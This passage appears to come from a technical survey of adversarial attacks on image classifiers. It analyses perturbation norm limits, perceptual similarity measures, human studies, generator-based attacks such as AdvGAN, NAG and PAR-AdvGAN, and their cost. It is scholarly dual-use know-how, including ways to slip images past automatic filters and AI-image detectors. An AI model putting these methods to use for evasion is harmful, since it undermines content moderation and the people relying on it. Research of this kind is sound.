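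Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, attacked four programs that tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures. Their generator, Tricker, redraws the whole image, limited only by a penalty on the RMS change. They compared it with MIG and MuMoDIG, which start afresh for each image and obey a hard L-infinity limit of 16. Averaged over the four programs and five sources of pictures, the RMS change was 5.7 levels for Tricker, 7.2 for MIG and 5.7 for MuMoDIG. After each attack, the programs recognised fewer than 2% of the generated pictures. The penalty therefore kept the typical change as small as a hard limit did, although the averages could hide large changes to a few pictures.

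The penalty worked much less well in *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026). The attack, LTA, uses part of the image generator Stable Diffusion to compress a photograph into a short code, then adjusts the code until the decoded picture fools a classifier. The loss includes a penalty on every value that changes by more than 16 levels. An attack that kept every value within 16 levels would score at least 24.0 decibels. LTA averaged 22.3 against ResNet-50 and 18.8 against VGG-16, which correspond to RMS changes of about 20 and 29 levels, both above the 16-level limit.

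The small size of the penalty helps explain why. LTA averages the excess over all pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale and multiplies it by 10. If every value in the picture exceeds the limit by 10 levels, the penalty is 10 × 10/255, or about 0.39. Cutting the classifier's probability for the correct class from 1% to 0.1% raises the fooling loss by 2.3, a gain several times larger than the penalty. When Shaar and colleagues varied the threshold from 4 to 32 levels, the average success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%, which is consistent with the threshold hardly mattering.

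### What a limit still allows

Hard bounds stop this growth, but each norm still allows some visible changes. GAP's L2 limit of 2,000 allows a change of about 5 levels to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image. It also allows 61 values to change by the full 255, since 255 × √61 is about 1,992. That is enough to turn a block of 4 by 5 pixels from black to white in all three colour channels. An attacker could instead change a 30 by 30 block by 38 levels. GAP's bird shape shows that a generator will concentrate its noise if that helps the attack.

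An L-infinity limit rules out the white speck but still allows visible patterns. Suppose the limit is 10 and a photograph shows a plain grey wall whose pixels all have the value 128. The attacker can write a word across the wall by raising the pixels in the letters to 138 and lowering the rest to 118. Most people could read it, because the letters would be 20 levels brighter than their background. The attacker could also raise every pixel by 10, which would only make the wall slightly brighter. Both changes have an L-infinity norm of 10 and the same L2 norm.

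The table compares the limits in use, with the lowest PSNR that an attack can reach while obeying each one.

| Limit | Used for | Largest RMS change | Lowest PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2.55 (0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale) | AdvGAN on ImageNet photographs | 2.55 | 40.0 dB |
| L2 2,000 on 224 by 224 pixels | Universal noise, GAP and earlier | 5.2 | 33.9 dB |
| L-infinity 8 | AdvGAN on CIFAR-10 | 8 | 30.1 dB |
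| L-infinity 10 | GAP, Cross-Domain Attack | 10 | 28.1 dB |
| L-infinity 16 | Many attacks on unfamiliar models | 16 | 24.0 dB |
| L-infinity 76.5 (0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale) | AdvGAN on MNIST digits | 76.5 | 10.5 dB |

The L2 limit of 2,000 looks stricter than an L-infinity limit of 8 when measured by PSNR, but only the L2 limit allows the white speck. PSNR depends on the total squared change, not on where the change falls.

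The MNIST limit does not make the noise invisible, since it lets every pixel change by up to 30% of the full range. Xiao and colleagues observe that AdvGAN's noise somewhat highlights the original digit, and they consider this realistic. A limit this large can at best keep the digit readable.

A size limit in some norms does not even keep a digit readable as its original class. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the most similar pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an L2 distance of only 3.21 on the 0 to 1 scale. Noise that uses AdvGAN's full limit of 0.3 at every pixel has an L2 norm of 8.4, though the digit would usually remain recognisable. An L2 limit loose enough to allow that noise also allows the attacker to swap the 7 for the 9. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 rules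 out the swap, because at least one pixel differs by 0.996. Goodfellow concludes that some norms preserve the label better than others, and notes that most work on adversarial examples uses L-infinity.

Sharif and colleagues tested the same weakness on people. They recruited 399 participants from the United States and ran a separate study for each of the L2, L-infinity and L0 norms, the last of which counts the changed pixels. Each participant saw 25 small images and picked the best of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples, which fooled a neural network but were not meant to mislead people. The third group saw images that the researchers had altered, within a similar limit, to mislead people as well.

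In the L0 study, the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels, or roughly 31 of 784, in 75 MNIST digits. People labelled the altered digits correctly only 3% of the time. Random guessing among ten labels would have given 10%, so the participants were seeing a different digit, not merely struggling to read a noisy picture.

That result comes from perhaps the most favourable case for the critics. L0 places no limit on how far a chosen pixel may move, and a few strokes can turn one handwritten digit into another. Changing what a large photograph shows is much harder when no value may move by more than 10 levels. Sharif and colleagues also stress that existing attacks may well be imperceptible, because the algorithms are not designed to mislead people. Their result concerns what the limit permits, so it matters more for defenders, who may train a classifier to keep its answer for every image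 inside the limit, including some that people would label differently.

### Measuring likeness with SSIM and LPIPS

Two other measures try to come closer to what people see. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images. For a window with mean values $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

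The first factor on each line compares brightness, and the second compares the pattern of light and dark. The constants keep the fraction stable. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

The three changes compared here all have an L-infinity norm of 10 and a PSNR of 28.1. The last row assumes that the noise is unrelated to the texture.

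| Change | Window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 10 | Plain grey, value 128 | 0.997 |
| Half the values rise by 10, half fall by 10 | Plain grey, value 128 | 0.37 |
| Half the values rise by 10, half fall by 10 | Texture with a standard deviation of 50 | 0.98 |

SSIM penalises noise heavily on a smooth surface and very little on gravel or foliage, whereas a norm gives the same noise the same value on any surface. SSIM is closer to what people see, since grain shows up in a clear sky and disappears in a hedge.

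Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, feeds both images to a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are, using weights based on human judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more alike. Sharif and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are disappointing because researchers had expected networks to represent similar-looking images in similar ways. Adversarial noise can push a network's responses far apart while the picture hardly changes, so LPIPS may exaggerate how visible the noise is.

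In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how closely attacked images resembled the originals. They tested four attacks that compute new noise for each image, all with an L-infinity limit of 16. PSNR ranged only from 28.1 to 28.6 decibels and SSIM from 0.70 to 0.71. They attribute the narrow range to the fixed step size that all four attacks share. Those PSNR values correspond to an RMS change of about 10 levels, roughly 60% of the maximum the limit allows.

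GAP's universal noise changes nearly every value by the full 10 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 28.1. By that measure, a generator that uses its full budget of 10 distorts the picture as much as these attacks do with a budget of 16.

Awad and colleagues found a much wider spread. The table gives the average SSIM of the altered pictures for each of the four programs they attacked.

| Program attacked | Tricker (penalty only) | MIG (limit of 16) | MuMoDIG (limit of 16) |
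|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GramNet | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| RINE | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SPAI | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The same limit of 16 produced values from 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the attack and the program it had to fool. MuMoDIG needed an RMS change of only 1.5 levels against GramNet but 9.9 against RINE. Tricker had no hard limit, yet its values stayed within a much narrower range. Against GramNet, it did worse than the bounded attacks, probably because a network that redraws the whole picture introduces some error everywhere, even when the program is easy to fool. Awad and colleagues caution that none of these measures replaces a study with people.

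### What people see at different limits

Xiao and colleagues did run such a study, on the 100 ImageNet photographs that AdvGAN had altered. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw an original and its altered copy for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices, about five for each pair, and nobody judged more than 20 pairs. They chose the altered photograph 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

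The paper attaches a margin of ±1.96 percentage points to this figure, which is too narrow for a 95% interval. With 500 independent choices, the interval runs from about 45% to 54%. If workers always recognised the original in some pairs and guessed in the rest, the lower end would mean that they recognised it in 10% of the pairs. The question also matters, because a worker may see that two photographs differ without knowing which is more realistic.

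The study's main limitation is that its noise was small. The limit was probably about 2.55 levels, a quarter of the usual limit for GAP and less than a sixth of the limit of 16. The study is good evidence that people rarely spot changes of two or three levels at a glance, but it provides very little evidence about the larger changes most generators make.

Shaar and colleagues tested stronger noise with a stricter question. Eight participants saw one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. The images included 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. P2FA and GI-FGSM are iterated attacks on pixel values, while DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, which generates an image from random noise in many small steps. The table shows the participants' answers alongside similarity measures for images made against ResNet-50.

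| Images | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Share that people called original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | – | 91.5% |
| P2FA | 26.9 dB | 0.76 | 0.23 | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 25.9 dB | 0.72 | 0.32 | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 23.3 dB | 0.76 | 0.12 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 22.3 dB | 0.74 | 0.23 | 19.0% |

People detected the two pixel attacks more than 80% of the time, without an original for comparison. Shaar and colleagues ran both attacks with the settings their inventors recommend, but do not state the size limits. The PSNR values are too low for a limit of 10 but fit a limit of 16. Noise of this strength is plainly visible to people looking for it.

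With only eight participants, the study can't settle much, and Shaar and colleagues call it a directional signal. Participants were also told to expect altered images, whereas a guard or a moderator may not expect them. Still, the gap between 91.5% and 11.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

Neither study tested a limit of 10, which lies between the limits they used. Full-strength noise at this limit has an RMS change of 10 levels, somewhat less than the 11.5 and 13 levels that the PSNR values imply for P2FA and GI-FGSM. Someone inspecting a smooth part of the picture could probably see the noise, though a casual viewer of a busy photograph might well miss it.

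None of the three measures reliably predicts people's answers. P2FA had the highest PSNR and SSIM, yet people noticed it most often. DiffAttack had the best LPIPS score and was noticed least often, but P2FA also scored well ahead of GI-FGSM on LPIPS, even though people noticed P2FA more often. The PSNR ranking was the same for all three models used to make the images.

Noise may also influence people who do not recognise it as an attack. Sharif and colleagues report that Elsayed and colleagues used adversarial examples to mislead both people and networks, although with larger perturbations than usual. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, the same examples can fool both networks and people who see them only briefly, but people withstand them under normal viewing.

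### Large changes that look natural

People can fail to notice large changes in pixel values. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, or shifting it by a few pixels, changes nearly every pixel value, but the picture looks almost the same. Sharif and colleagues measured two small images, of a dog and a horse, that had fooled a classifier after such a change. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and at least one had moved by about 222 levels. The RMS change was at least 73 levels, more than four times the largest that a limit of 16 allows.

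An unrestricted attack uses this gap by dropping the norm limit and requiring only that the result look natural or keep its meaning. To avoid producing nonsense, such attacks usually rely on a generative model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like. Shaar and colleagues trace the approach to earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Song and colleagues, that confined the changes to a learned space of images and altered higher-level attributes instead of single pixels.

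DiffAttack is the clearest success in the 2026 study. Its PSNR of 23.3 corresponds to an RMS change of about 17 levels, so its changes cannot all have been within a limit of 16. People nevertheless called its images original 57% of the time, compared with 11.5% for P2FA, whose changes were a third smaller. Whether people notice a change evidently depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

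People suspected 43% of the DiffAttack images, about five times the 8.5% of clean images they suspected. Shaar and colleagues give 50% as the chance level, but the 57% of DiffAttack images called original does not mean that viewers were guessing. Viewers who could not tell the difference would have called 91.5% of the altered images original, as they did with the clean ones. DiffAttack made large changes much harder to see, but not invisible. It also fooled far fewer unfamiliar models than P2FA did.

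LTA shows that using a generative model does not guarantee natural-looking images. Its decoder can produce only the kinds of change it learned from ordinary pictures, which are mostly smooth shifts spread over a region instead of fine grain. People still spotted 81% of its images, the same share as for GI-FGSM. Programs that clean noise from images were less effective against LTA's smooth changes than against GI-FGSM's grain.

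In LTA, there was a tradeoff between fooling other models and keeping the image close to the original. Adjusting the code with no penalty or smoothing fooled the other models 96.8% of the time on average, with an SSIM of 0.61. Smoothing the change to the code after every tenth step raised the SSIM to 0.77 but cut the success rate to 82.0%. The penalty on changes above 16 levels, the part that resembles a norm limit, barely affected either figure, moving the SSIM from 0.61 to 0.62.

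One control experiment is evidence against equating the size of a change with its visibility. Shaar and colleagues passed photographs through the encoder and decoder without attacking them. The copies had a PSNR of 26.0 decibels, or an RMS change of about 13 levels. A hard limit of 10 levels would have rejected these harmless copies and accepted the word written across the grey wall.

The weak point of unrestricted attacks is that their naturalness is hard to check. Anyone can check a norm limit by subtracting one image from the other and measuring the difference. Checking naturalness requires human judges, who are slow and expensive, or a measure such as LPIPS, which can be wrong. These measures are also less informative for attacks like DiffAttack that optimise for perceptual similarity, because a good score partly reflects the attack's own objective.

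### When it does not matter that people notice

The remaining premise is that an attack fails once people notice it. Sharif and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that airport staff who recognise a disguise can stop the wearer by ordinary means, whatever the face-recognition system reports. This reasoning assumes that someone is looking, recognises the change as an attack, and can act in time, but many attackers would face no such person.

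Often nobody looks at the image when it is classified. Niu and colleagues tested their noise on the image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which return labels for a picture without anyone necessarily viewing it. Someone who wants to get a forbidden image past an automatic filter does not care whether the filter's owner would have found it grainy, and the people who eventually see the image may not mind either.

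Other attacks are visible but don't look suspicious. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists attacks that use fake eyeglasses, adversarial stickers and 3D-printed objects, and notes that such attacks are hard even to specify mathematically. Everybody can see the glasses, but most people see nothing unusual about them. Sharif and colleagues mention pictures that look harmless or meaningless to people but that a classifier labels as street signs. The attacker does not try to imitate an original image in either case.

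A person may notice the noise too late to stop the attack. By the time a passenger sees odd marks on a stop sign, the car's classifier may have already misread it. Stopping the attack would require someone to inspect signs and remove the marks, which has little to do with how large the marks are.

Attacks on programs that detect AI-generated pictures are an intermediate case. The attacker wants both the program and people to take a generated picture for a photograph, so visible noise would defeat the purpose. But people never see the unaltered version, so the picture only has to look like a plausible photograph and does not have to match any particular image closely. A norm limit keeps the altered picture close to the original, which is more than this attacker needs, and does not ensure that it looks plausible.

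The premise therefore holds for some attackers but not for many others. It holds best when a person checks each image, knows what to expect and can reject it. For attackers who face such a check, AdvGAN's study reasonably supports a limit of 2 or 3 levels, and there is evidence against a limit of 16.

### Why researchers keep the norm

A better argument for norm limits than invisibility is that they make experiments comparable. Niu and colleagues' four attacks distorted the images almost equally, with PSNR values within half a decibel of each other, yet their average success rates against nine models ranged from 64.7% to 82.1%. Since none of the attacks used noticeably stronger noise, the difference must come from how well they work.

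LTA's results are harder to interpret because it has no such limit. Its noise from ResNet-50 succeeded against other models 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the best rival. But LTA's RMS change was about 20 levels, and P2FA's was about 11.5. LTA may have done better because its method is better or because it changed the images more, and it is unclear from the published figures which is true.

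Attacks held to the same limit can add very different amounts of noise, so comparing them is not always fair. Under one limit, Awad and colleagues' bounded attacks produced RMS changes from 1.5 to 10 levels. Reporting the actual size of the noise alongside the limit fixes most of this problem and takes no extra effort.

An L-infinity limit also helps defenders because it defines an exact set of images, so they can train a classifier on the worst cases in that set and say precisely what the classifier should withstand. Nobody can write down the set of all images that look natural, or all possible pairs of eyeglasses. Goodfellow makes a similar point when he calls norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically.

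*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* reports that models hardened against L-infinity noise remain vulnerable to slight rotations and shifts, which people hardly notice. It argues that any single type of perturbation that is simple to define is probably not enough. A defence that holds at a limit of 8 or 16 has been shown to resist only noise of that size and type, and an attacker could instead rotate the picture by a few degrees.

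## What one forward pass can learn

Unlike an iterated attack, a trained generator perturbs a new image in one forward pass, using the same weights for every image and without a gradient from the classifier for that image.

### The gap between the best noise and the generator's noise

Once the classifier is frozen, the best perturbation within a given budget is a fixed function of the image and its label, so a network can try to learn it. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) begins with a simple case, logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability for one of two classes. Under an L-infinity budget of 10 and with weights of (2, −1, 0.5), the best perturbation is (−10, 10, −10) for every image of class 1 and (10, −10, 10) for every image of class 0. A network can learn these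 two answers once instead of finding them again for each image, as an attack that starts afresh does.

In a deep classifier, the best perturbation differs from image to image. If similar images need similar perturbations, though, what a generator learns from one image helps with the next. The loss from using the generator instead of the best perturbation for an image is

$$\text{gap}(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y) \;-\; L(f(x+G(x)), y)$$

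The gap is never negative for a generator that obeys the budget, because the maximum is taken over a set that includes the generator's own perturbation. A gap in loss doesn't always make the attack less successful. With two classes, any loss above about 0.69 means a wrong answer, so noise that raises the loss to 2 fools the classifier just as noise that raises it to 9 does.

The gap has three sources. A network of limited capacity may be unable to represent the best perturbation for every image, whatever its weights. Training on too few images or for too few steps may not find the network's best weights. The generator may also receive images unlike its training set. Suppose the best perturbations reach an average loss of 9, the best possible weights for a given architecture reach 8, and the trained generator reaches 6. Limited capacity then accounts for 1 point of the gap and limited training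 for 2. If the same generator reaches only 3 on X-rays, where the ideal weights would also reach 8, the unfamiliar images account for another 3.

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large classifier, so researchers compare generators with a strong iterated attack such as PGD. PGD may miss the best perturbation, so the measured gap can be too small or even negative. Haldar and Song report that the learned attack was stronger than PGD at larger budgets in their regression tests, which means PGD had not found the maximum there.

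Cross-Domain Attack later did far better than GAP's image-dependent noise against VGG-16, also in one forward pass and with the same limit on noise size. Most of GAP's shortfall therefore came from its loss, architecture or training rather than from the limit of one pass.

### When a network can copy the ideal attack

Haldar and Song ask under what conditions an attacker could make the gap as small as they like. They construct the ideal perturbation by following a path from the original image up the gradient of the loss. At the edge of the budget, the path continues along the edge in any direction that still raises the loss, and it stops when there is none. A small extra push keeps it from stopping at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some direction. PGD follows roughly the same path in finite steps, and FGSM covers it in a single step.

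Their first theorem is that this path ends at the best perturbation for the image. It assumes that the loss is twice differentiable almost everywhere and has a finite number of critical points, where its gradient is zero. These points must also be non-degenerate, which rules out flat stretches, and at least ε apart.

The proof supports a weaker conclusion because it checks only the conditions for a local maximum, a perturbation that no small adjustment can improve. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and is lowest one level below the pixel's current value. It rises to 3 if the pixel goes up by 10 and to 8 if the pixel goes down by 10. The path climbs to +10 and stops at a loss of 3, missing the higher loss of 8 at -10. This loss has only one critical point within the budget, so the condition on spacing does not exclude it. A network that copied the path's endpoint perfectly would match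 a very careful PGD run, which may still fall short of the best perturbation.

Real classifiers fit the assumptions only loosely. VGG and ResNet classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the gradient of the loss jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Critical points need not be isolated either. In linear regression with two input variables, the squared error is zero along a line of inputs. Haldar and Song use linear regression as an introductory example, and the best perturbation is still easy to find there, so the assumptions are stricter than necessary, at least in simple cases.

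The next step describes the ideal attack as a function of the image. Images whose uphill paths lead to the same critical point form a region. Within a region, a small change to the image changes the ideal perturbation only slightly, but at a border between regions the perturbation can jump. Haldar and Song then prove that a ReLU network can reproduce such a function to within any chosen error, except on a small share of images near the borders. If $W$ is the network's width or its number of non-zero weights, whichever is smaller, then

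$$\text{error} = O\big(W^{-\omega/d}\big), \qquad \text{share of images excepted} = O\big(W^{-1/d}\big)$$

Here ω measures how smooth the function is within each region, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the images, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This dimension can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

Suppose ω is 2. If $d$ is 4, halving the error requires a network 4 times as large, and halving the share of excepted images requires one 16 times as large. If $d$ is 20, the factors are 1,024 and about a million. Greater smoothness makes the error fall faster as the network grows, but it doesn't speed up the reduction in the share of excepted images, which lie near the borders.

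The rates also leave out constants. In the proof, the size of the network depends on a constant that involves $5^D$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $5^D$ has about 105,000 digits. Working generators are vastly smaller, so the theorem does not explain why they succeed. It only rules out the possibility that no network could represent the ideal attack.

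The approximation result also does not guarantee that training will find the right network. Another theorem, about adversarial training, allows for limited data but assumes that the optimiser comes very close to the best network for that data. The approximation result applies only to images from the assumed distribution and to a single known classifier, so it does not cover images from other distributions or transfer to other classifiers.

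The ideal attack also takes the correct label as an input, whereas GAP's generator receives only the image. In the logistic regression example, the label determines the whole perturbation, so a generator without it would first have to classify the image.

Haldar and Song tested the idea on small problems, mainly points in a plane arranged in shapes such as circles and moons. They trained a classifier and an attack network against each other, with a budget of 0.2. Under an L2 limit, the learned attack pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient. It caused fewer errors than PGD on two of the datasets and about the same number on the moons. The PGD baseline had 50 steps and ten restarts, and it stopped on each point once the classifier got it wrong, which favours the error count over the loss. With only two inputs, $d$ is at most 2, where the theorem's requirements on a network are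 lowest, so the experiments are weak evidence about photographs.

### One pattern or a whole family

A generator that receives the image can learn a perturbation for each image. If it receives the same random array every time, as in GAP's universal attack, it can learn only one pattern. If it receives new random numbers each time, it can learn a distribution of patterns, each of which should work on most images. More training cannot fully remove a universal pattern's disadvantage against per-image perturbations, because the pattern cannot adapt to the image.

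*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) trains a generator, called a universal adversarial network (UAN), to turn 100 random numbers into a pattern the size of an image. The preprint appeared 12 hours after GAP's and three days before NAG's. A multiplier scales the pattern, starting at about a tenth of the budget and rising towards the full budget whenever the training loss stops improving. One term of the loss compares the log-probability of the original class with that of the most probable other class, and stops falling once the other class leads. A second term penalizes the norm, so the method combines a hard bound with a soft penalty.

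The table gives misclassification rates for Hayes and Danezis's generator and for the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs kept out of the generator's training. Without an attack, the three classifiers misclassified 29.0%, 21.6% and 22.8% of images.

| Budget | Classifier | UAN | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 = 2,000 | VGG-19 | 86.0% | 88.6% |
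| L2 = 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| L2 = 2,000 | Inception-v3 | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| L-infinity = 10 | VGG-19 | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| L-infinity = 10 | ResNet-152 | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| L-infinity = 10 | Inception-v3 | 77.1% | 73.8% |

Hayes and Danezis's claim that the UAN consistently outperformed the iterative method holds on held-out images only under the L-infinity budget, where its lead on ResNet-152 is too small to mean much. Under the L2 budget, the UAN lost on two of the three classifiers. The split was the same on CIFAR-10.

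Hayes and Danezis also compared, on CIFAR-10, a UAN trained on one fixed random input with a UAN trained on changing ones. The misclassification rates differed by at most one percentage point, so learning many patterns seemed to weaken the attack very little. But the patterns may not have been very different from one another. The loss does not reward variety, and Hayes and Danezis describe the structural similarity between patterns from different inputs as high, although it never exceeded an SSIM of 0.8 on ImageNet.

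NAG rewards variety directly. Its generator turns ten random numbers into a pattern, limited to ±10 by a final tanh. The fooling loss is $-\log(1 - q'_c)$, where $q'_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives its original answer after the perturbation. For the diversity loss, the attacker adds two different patterns from the same batch to the same photograph and compares the classifier's two outputs:

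$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\; f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\delta_{n'}$ is another pattern chosen at random from the batch, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of probabilities point in the same direction. Suppose one pattern makes the classifier output (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and another makes it output (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The distance is about 0.74. If both patterns produced the first output, the distance would be 0, even if the patterns looked completely different. The loss rewards a larger distance, so it favors patterns that lead to different wrong answers.

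Both losses had equal weight in the main experiments. For each of seven ImageNet classifiers, *NAG* reports the average fooling ratio of 100 patterns. The averages ranged from 77.6% on VGG-16 to 96.4% on CaffeNet. Six of the classifiers had published results for the iterative method, and NAG's average was higher on five of those six. The largest difference was on GoogLeNet, where NAG averaged 90.4% and the iterative method 78.9%. On VGG-16, NAG was 0.7 points lower.

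In this method, variety did involve a trade-off. The table shows how changing the weight of the diversity loss affected attacks on ResNet-50. The last column gives the number of labels that made up 95% of the classifier's predictions after the attack.

| Weight of diversity loss | Fooling ratio | Labels covering 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |

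The label count is only indirect evidence of a family of patterns, since even a single pattern could send different photographs to many different labels. Better evidence comes from moving in small steps between two random inputs. The patterns changed smoothly along the way, and each intermediate pattern still had a high fooling ratio. The *NAG* paper describes this as modelling the distribution of universal perturbations, but the generator learns only a small part of the set of patterns that work, because its ten input numbers can vary the output in at most ten independent directions out of 150,528.

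These methods can also perform worse when training data is limited. The table gives *NAG*'s fooling ratio on ResNet-152 for training sets of different sizes.

| Training images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | 61.5% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 87.2% | 91.2% |

With one image per class, the generator fell almost 30 points short of what the same method achieved with fifty. Hayes and Danezis also got much better results with more data, although they concluded that the amount makes no significant difference. A UAN trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of new images, and the classifier was already wrong on about 6% without an attack. With 10,000 training images, the rate was 80.2%, close to the 85.1% they report for the full set. The gain from extra data levels off only after thousands of images.

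### How many images repay the training

A generator saves time on each image but costs time to train. If training takes $T$ seconds, a per-image attack takes $t_a$ seconds and a pass through the generator takes $t_g$, the generator becomes cheaper overall after

$$N = \frac{T}{t_a - t_g}$$

images. Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of several attacks on the same graphics card, in images per second. PAR-AdvGAN is their own generator.

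| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 176.5 | 116.7 | 76.1 |
| PGD | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| PAR-AdvGAN | 335.5 | 291.3 | 332.8 |

FGSM and PGD slow down as the classifier gets larger, because they have to run it. The generator doesn't use the classifier after training, so its speed hardly depends on it.

On Inception-v3, PGD takes 0.182 seconds per image and the generator takes 0.003. If training the generator takes ten hours, a figure invented for illustration, it makes up that time against PGD after about 201,000 images. It saves only 0.0027 seconds per image over FGSM, so there it needs about 13.4 million images. A faster generator would barely change the comparison with PGD, because nearly all the saving comes from no longer running PGD. GAP's reported 0.27 milliseconds would lower the 201,000 figure by less than 2%.

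The formula assumes that both attacks succeed equally often, but the gap makes that doubtful. An attacker who still has access to the classifier can combine them by running the generator on every image and PGD only on the images where the generator fails. If the generator fools the classifier on 800 of 1,000 images, the combination takes about 39 seconds at these speeds, compared with 182 seconds for PGD alone.

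An attacker who wanted targeted noise for all thousand ImageNet classes would need to train a thousand ATNs or GAP generators, which would take 10,000 hours at the assumed rate. The attacker may also have to repeat the training for each new classifier.

Speed matters when there are many images or little time for each. At the measured speeds, perturbing the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet once would take PGD about 65 hours and the generator about one hour. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, which is too little for this PGD but enough for the generator or FGSM. Someone trying to get a single photograph past a filter would not notice saving a fifth of a second, and would do better with PGD, the stronger attack. Even for one image, though, the generator has the advantage of not needing access to the classifier at the time of the attack.

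### Applying the generator several times

An attacker can also run a generator a few times on the same image, which takes more computation than one pass but far less than PGD. AdvGAN is badly suited to this because its noise grows with each pass. GENADA's iterated form avoids this problem by dividing the noise budget among the passes.

PAR-AdvGAN, short for "Progressive Auto-Regression AdvGAN", trains the generator for repeated use instead. Each pass takes both the current image and the original $x_0$ as input:

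$$x^{t} = \text{clip}\big(x^{t-1} + G(x^{t-1}, x_0)\big)$$

During training, Zhang and colleagues apply the generator ten times to each batch and update its weights after every pass. The loss has a fooling term, a discriminator term and two penalties, one on the L2 norm of the latest change and one on the L2 distance from the original. AdvGAN lacks the second penalty when an attacker applies it repeatedly. The generator still gets no gradient from the classifier during an attack, so each pass corrects the image using what the generator learned in training, without information on whether the last pass succeeded.

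The next table shows the average success rate of PAR-AdvGAN's noise on seven or eight models not used in training. The number in brackets is the perturbation rate, which Zhang and colleagues do not define. It appears to be the typical change per value in pixel levels, since for FGSM it is slightly below the budget. The AdvGAN columns show results from single passes through generators trained with three different limits.

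| Trained against | PAR-AdvGAN, 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | AdvGAN, smallest noise | AdvGAN, middle | AdvGAN, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 55.6% (8.3) | 66.5% (9.3) | 72.8% (10.0) | 31.0% (8.4) | 58.0% (9.9) | 63.8% (10.3) |
| Inception-v4 | 47.4% (9.6) | 59.2% (11.0) | 63.7% (11.6) | 35.5% (9.6) | 57.4% (11.7) | 49.4% (12.1) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 52.2% (9.8) | 55.5% (10.6) | 57.2% (10.8) | 32.9% (10.7) | 39.4% (11.6) | 73.7% (12.6) |

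More passes raised the success rate every time, but they also made the noise larger. On Inception-v3, the second pass added 10.9 points of success and about one level of noise. Without a test that holds the noise size constant, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra pass rather than the extra noise.

PAR-AdvGAN's clearest improvement over AdvGAN comes in a single pass, before any repetition. When both were trained against Inception-v3 and used nearly the same amount of noise, PAR-AdvGAN's success rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. In that pass the current image and the original are identical, so the second input adds no information, and the improvement must come from how Zhang and colleagues trained the generator. AdvGAN's results also vary a great deal, and its 73.7% success rate in the last row is higher than any PAR-AdvGAN achieved against Inception-v3, though with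 more noise.

Running the network several times per image saves less time than running it once. If the measured 335.5 images per second refers to one pass, three passes would run at about 112 images per second, slower than FGSM on Inception-v3 but still 20 times as fast as PGD. Training with ten passes per batch also takes longer. If it took ten times the assumed ten hours, a three-pass attack would need to process about 2.1 million images before its total time, including training, fell below PGD's.

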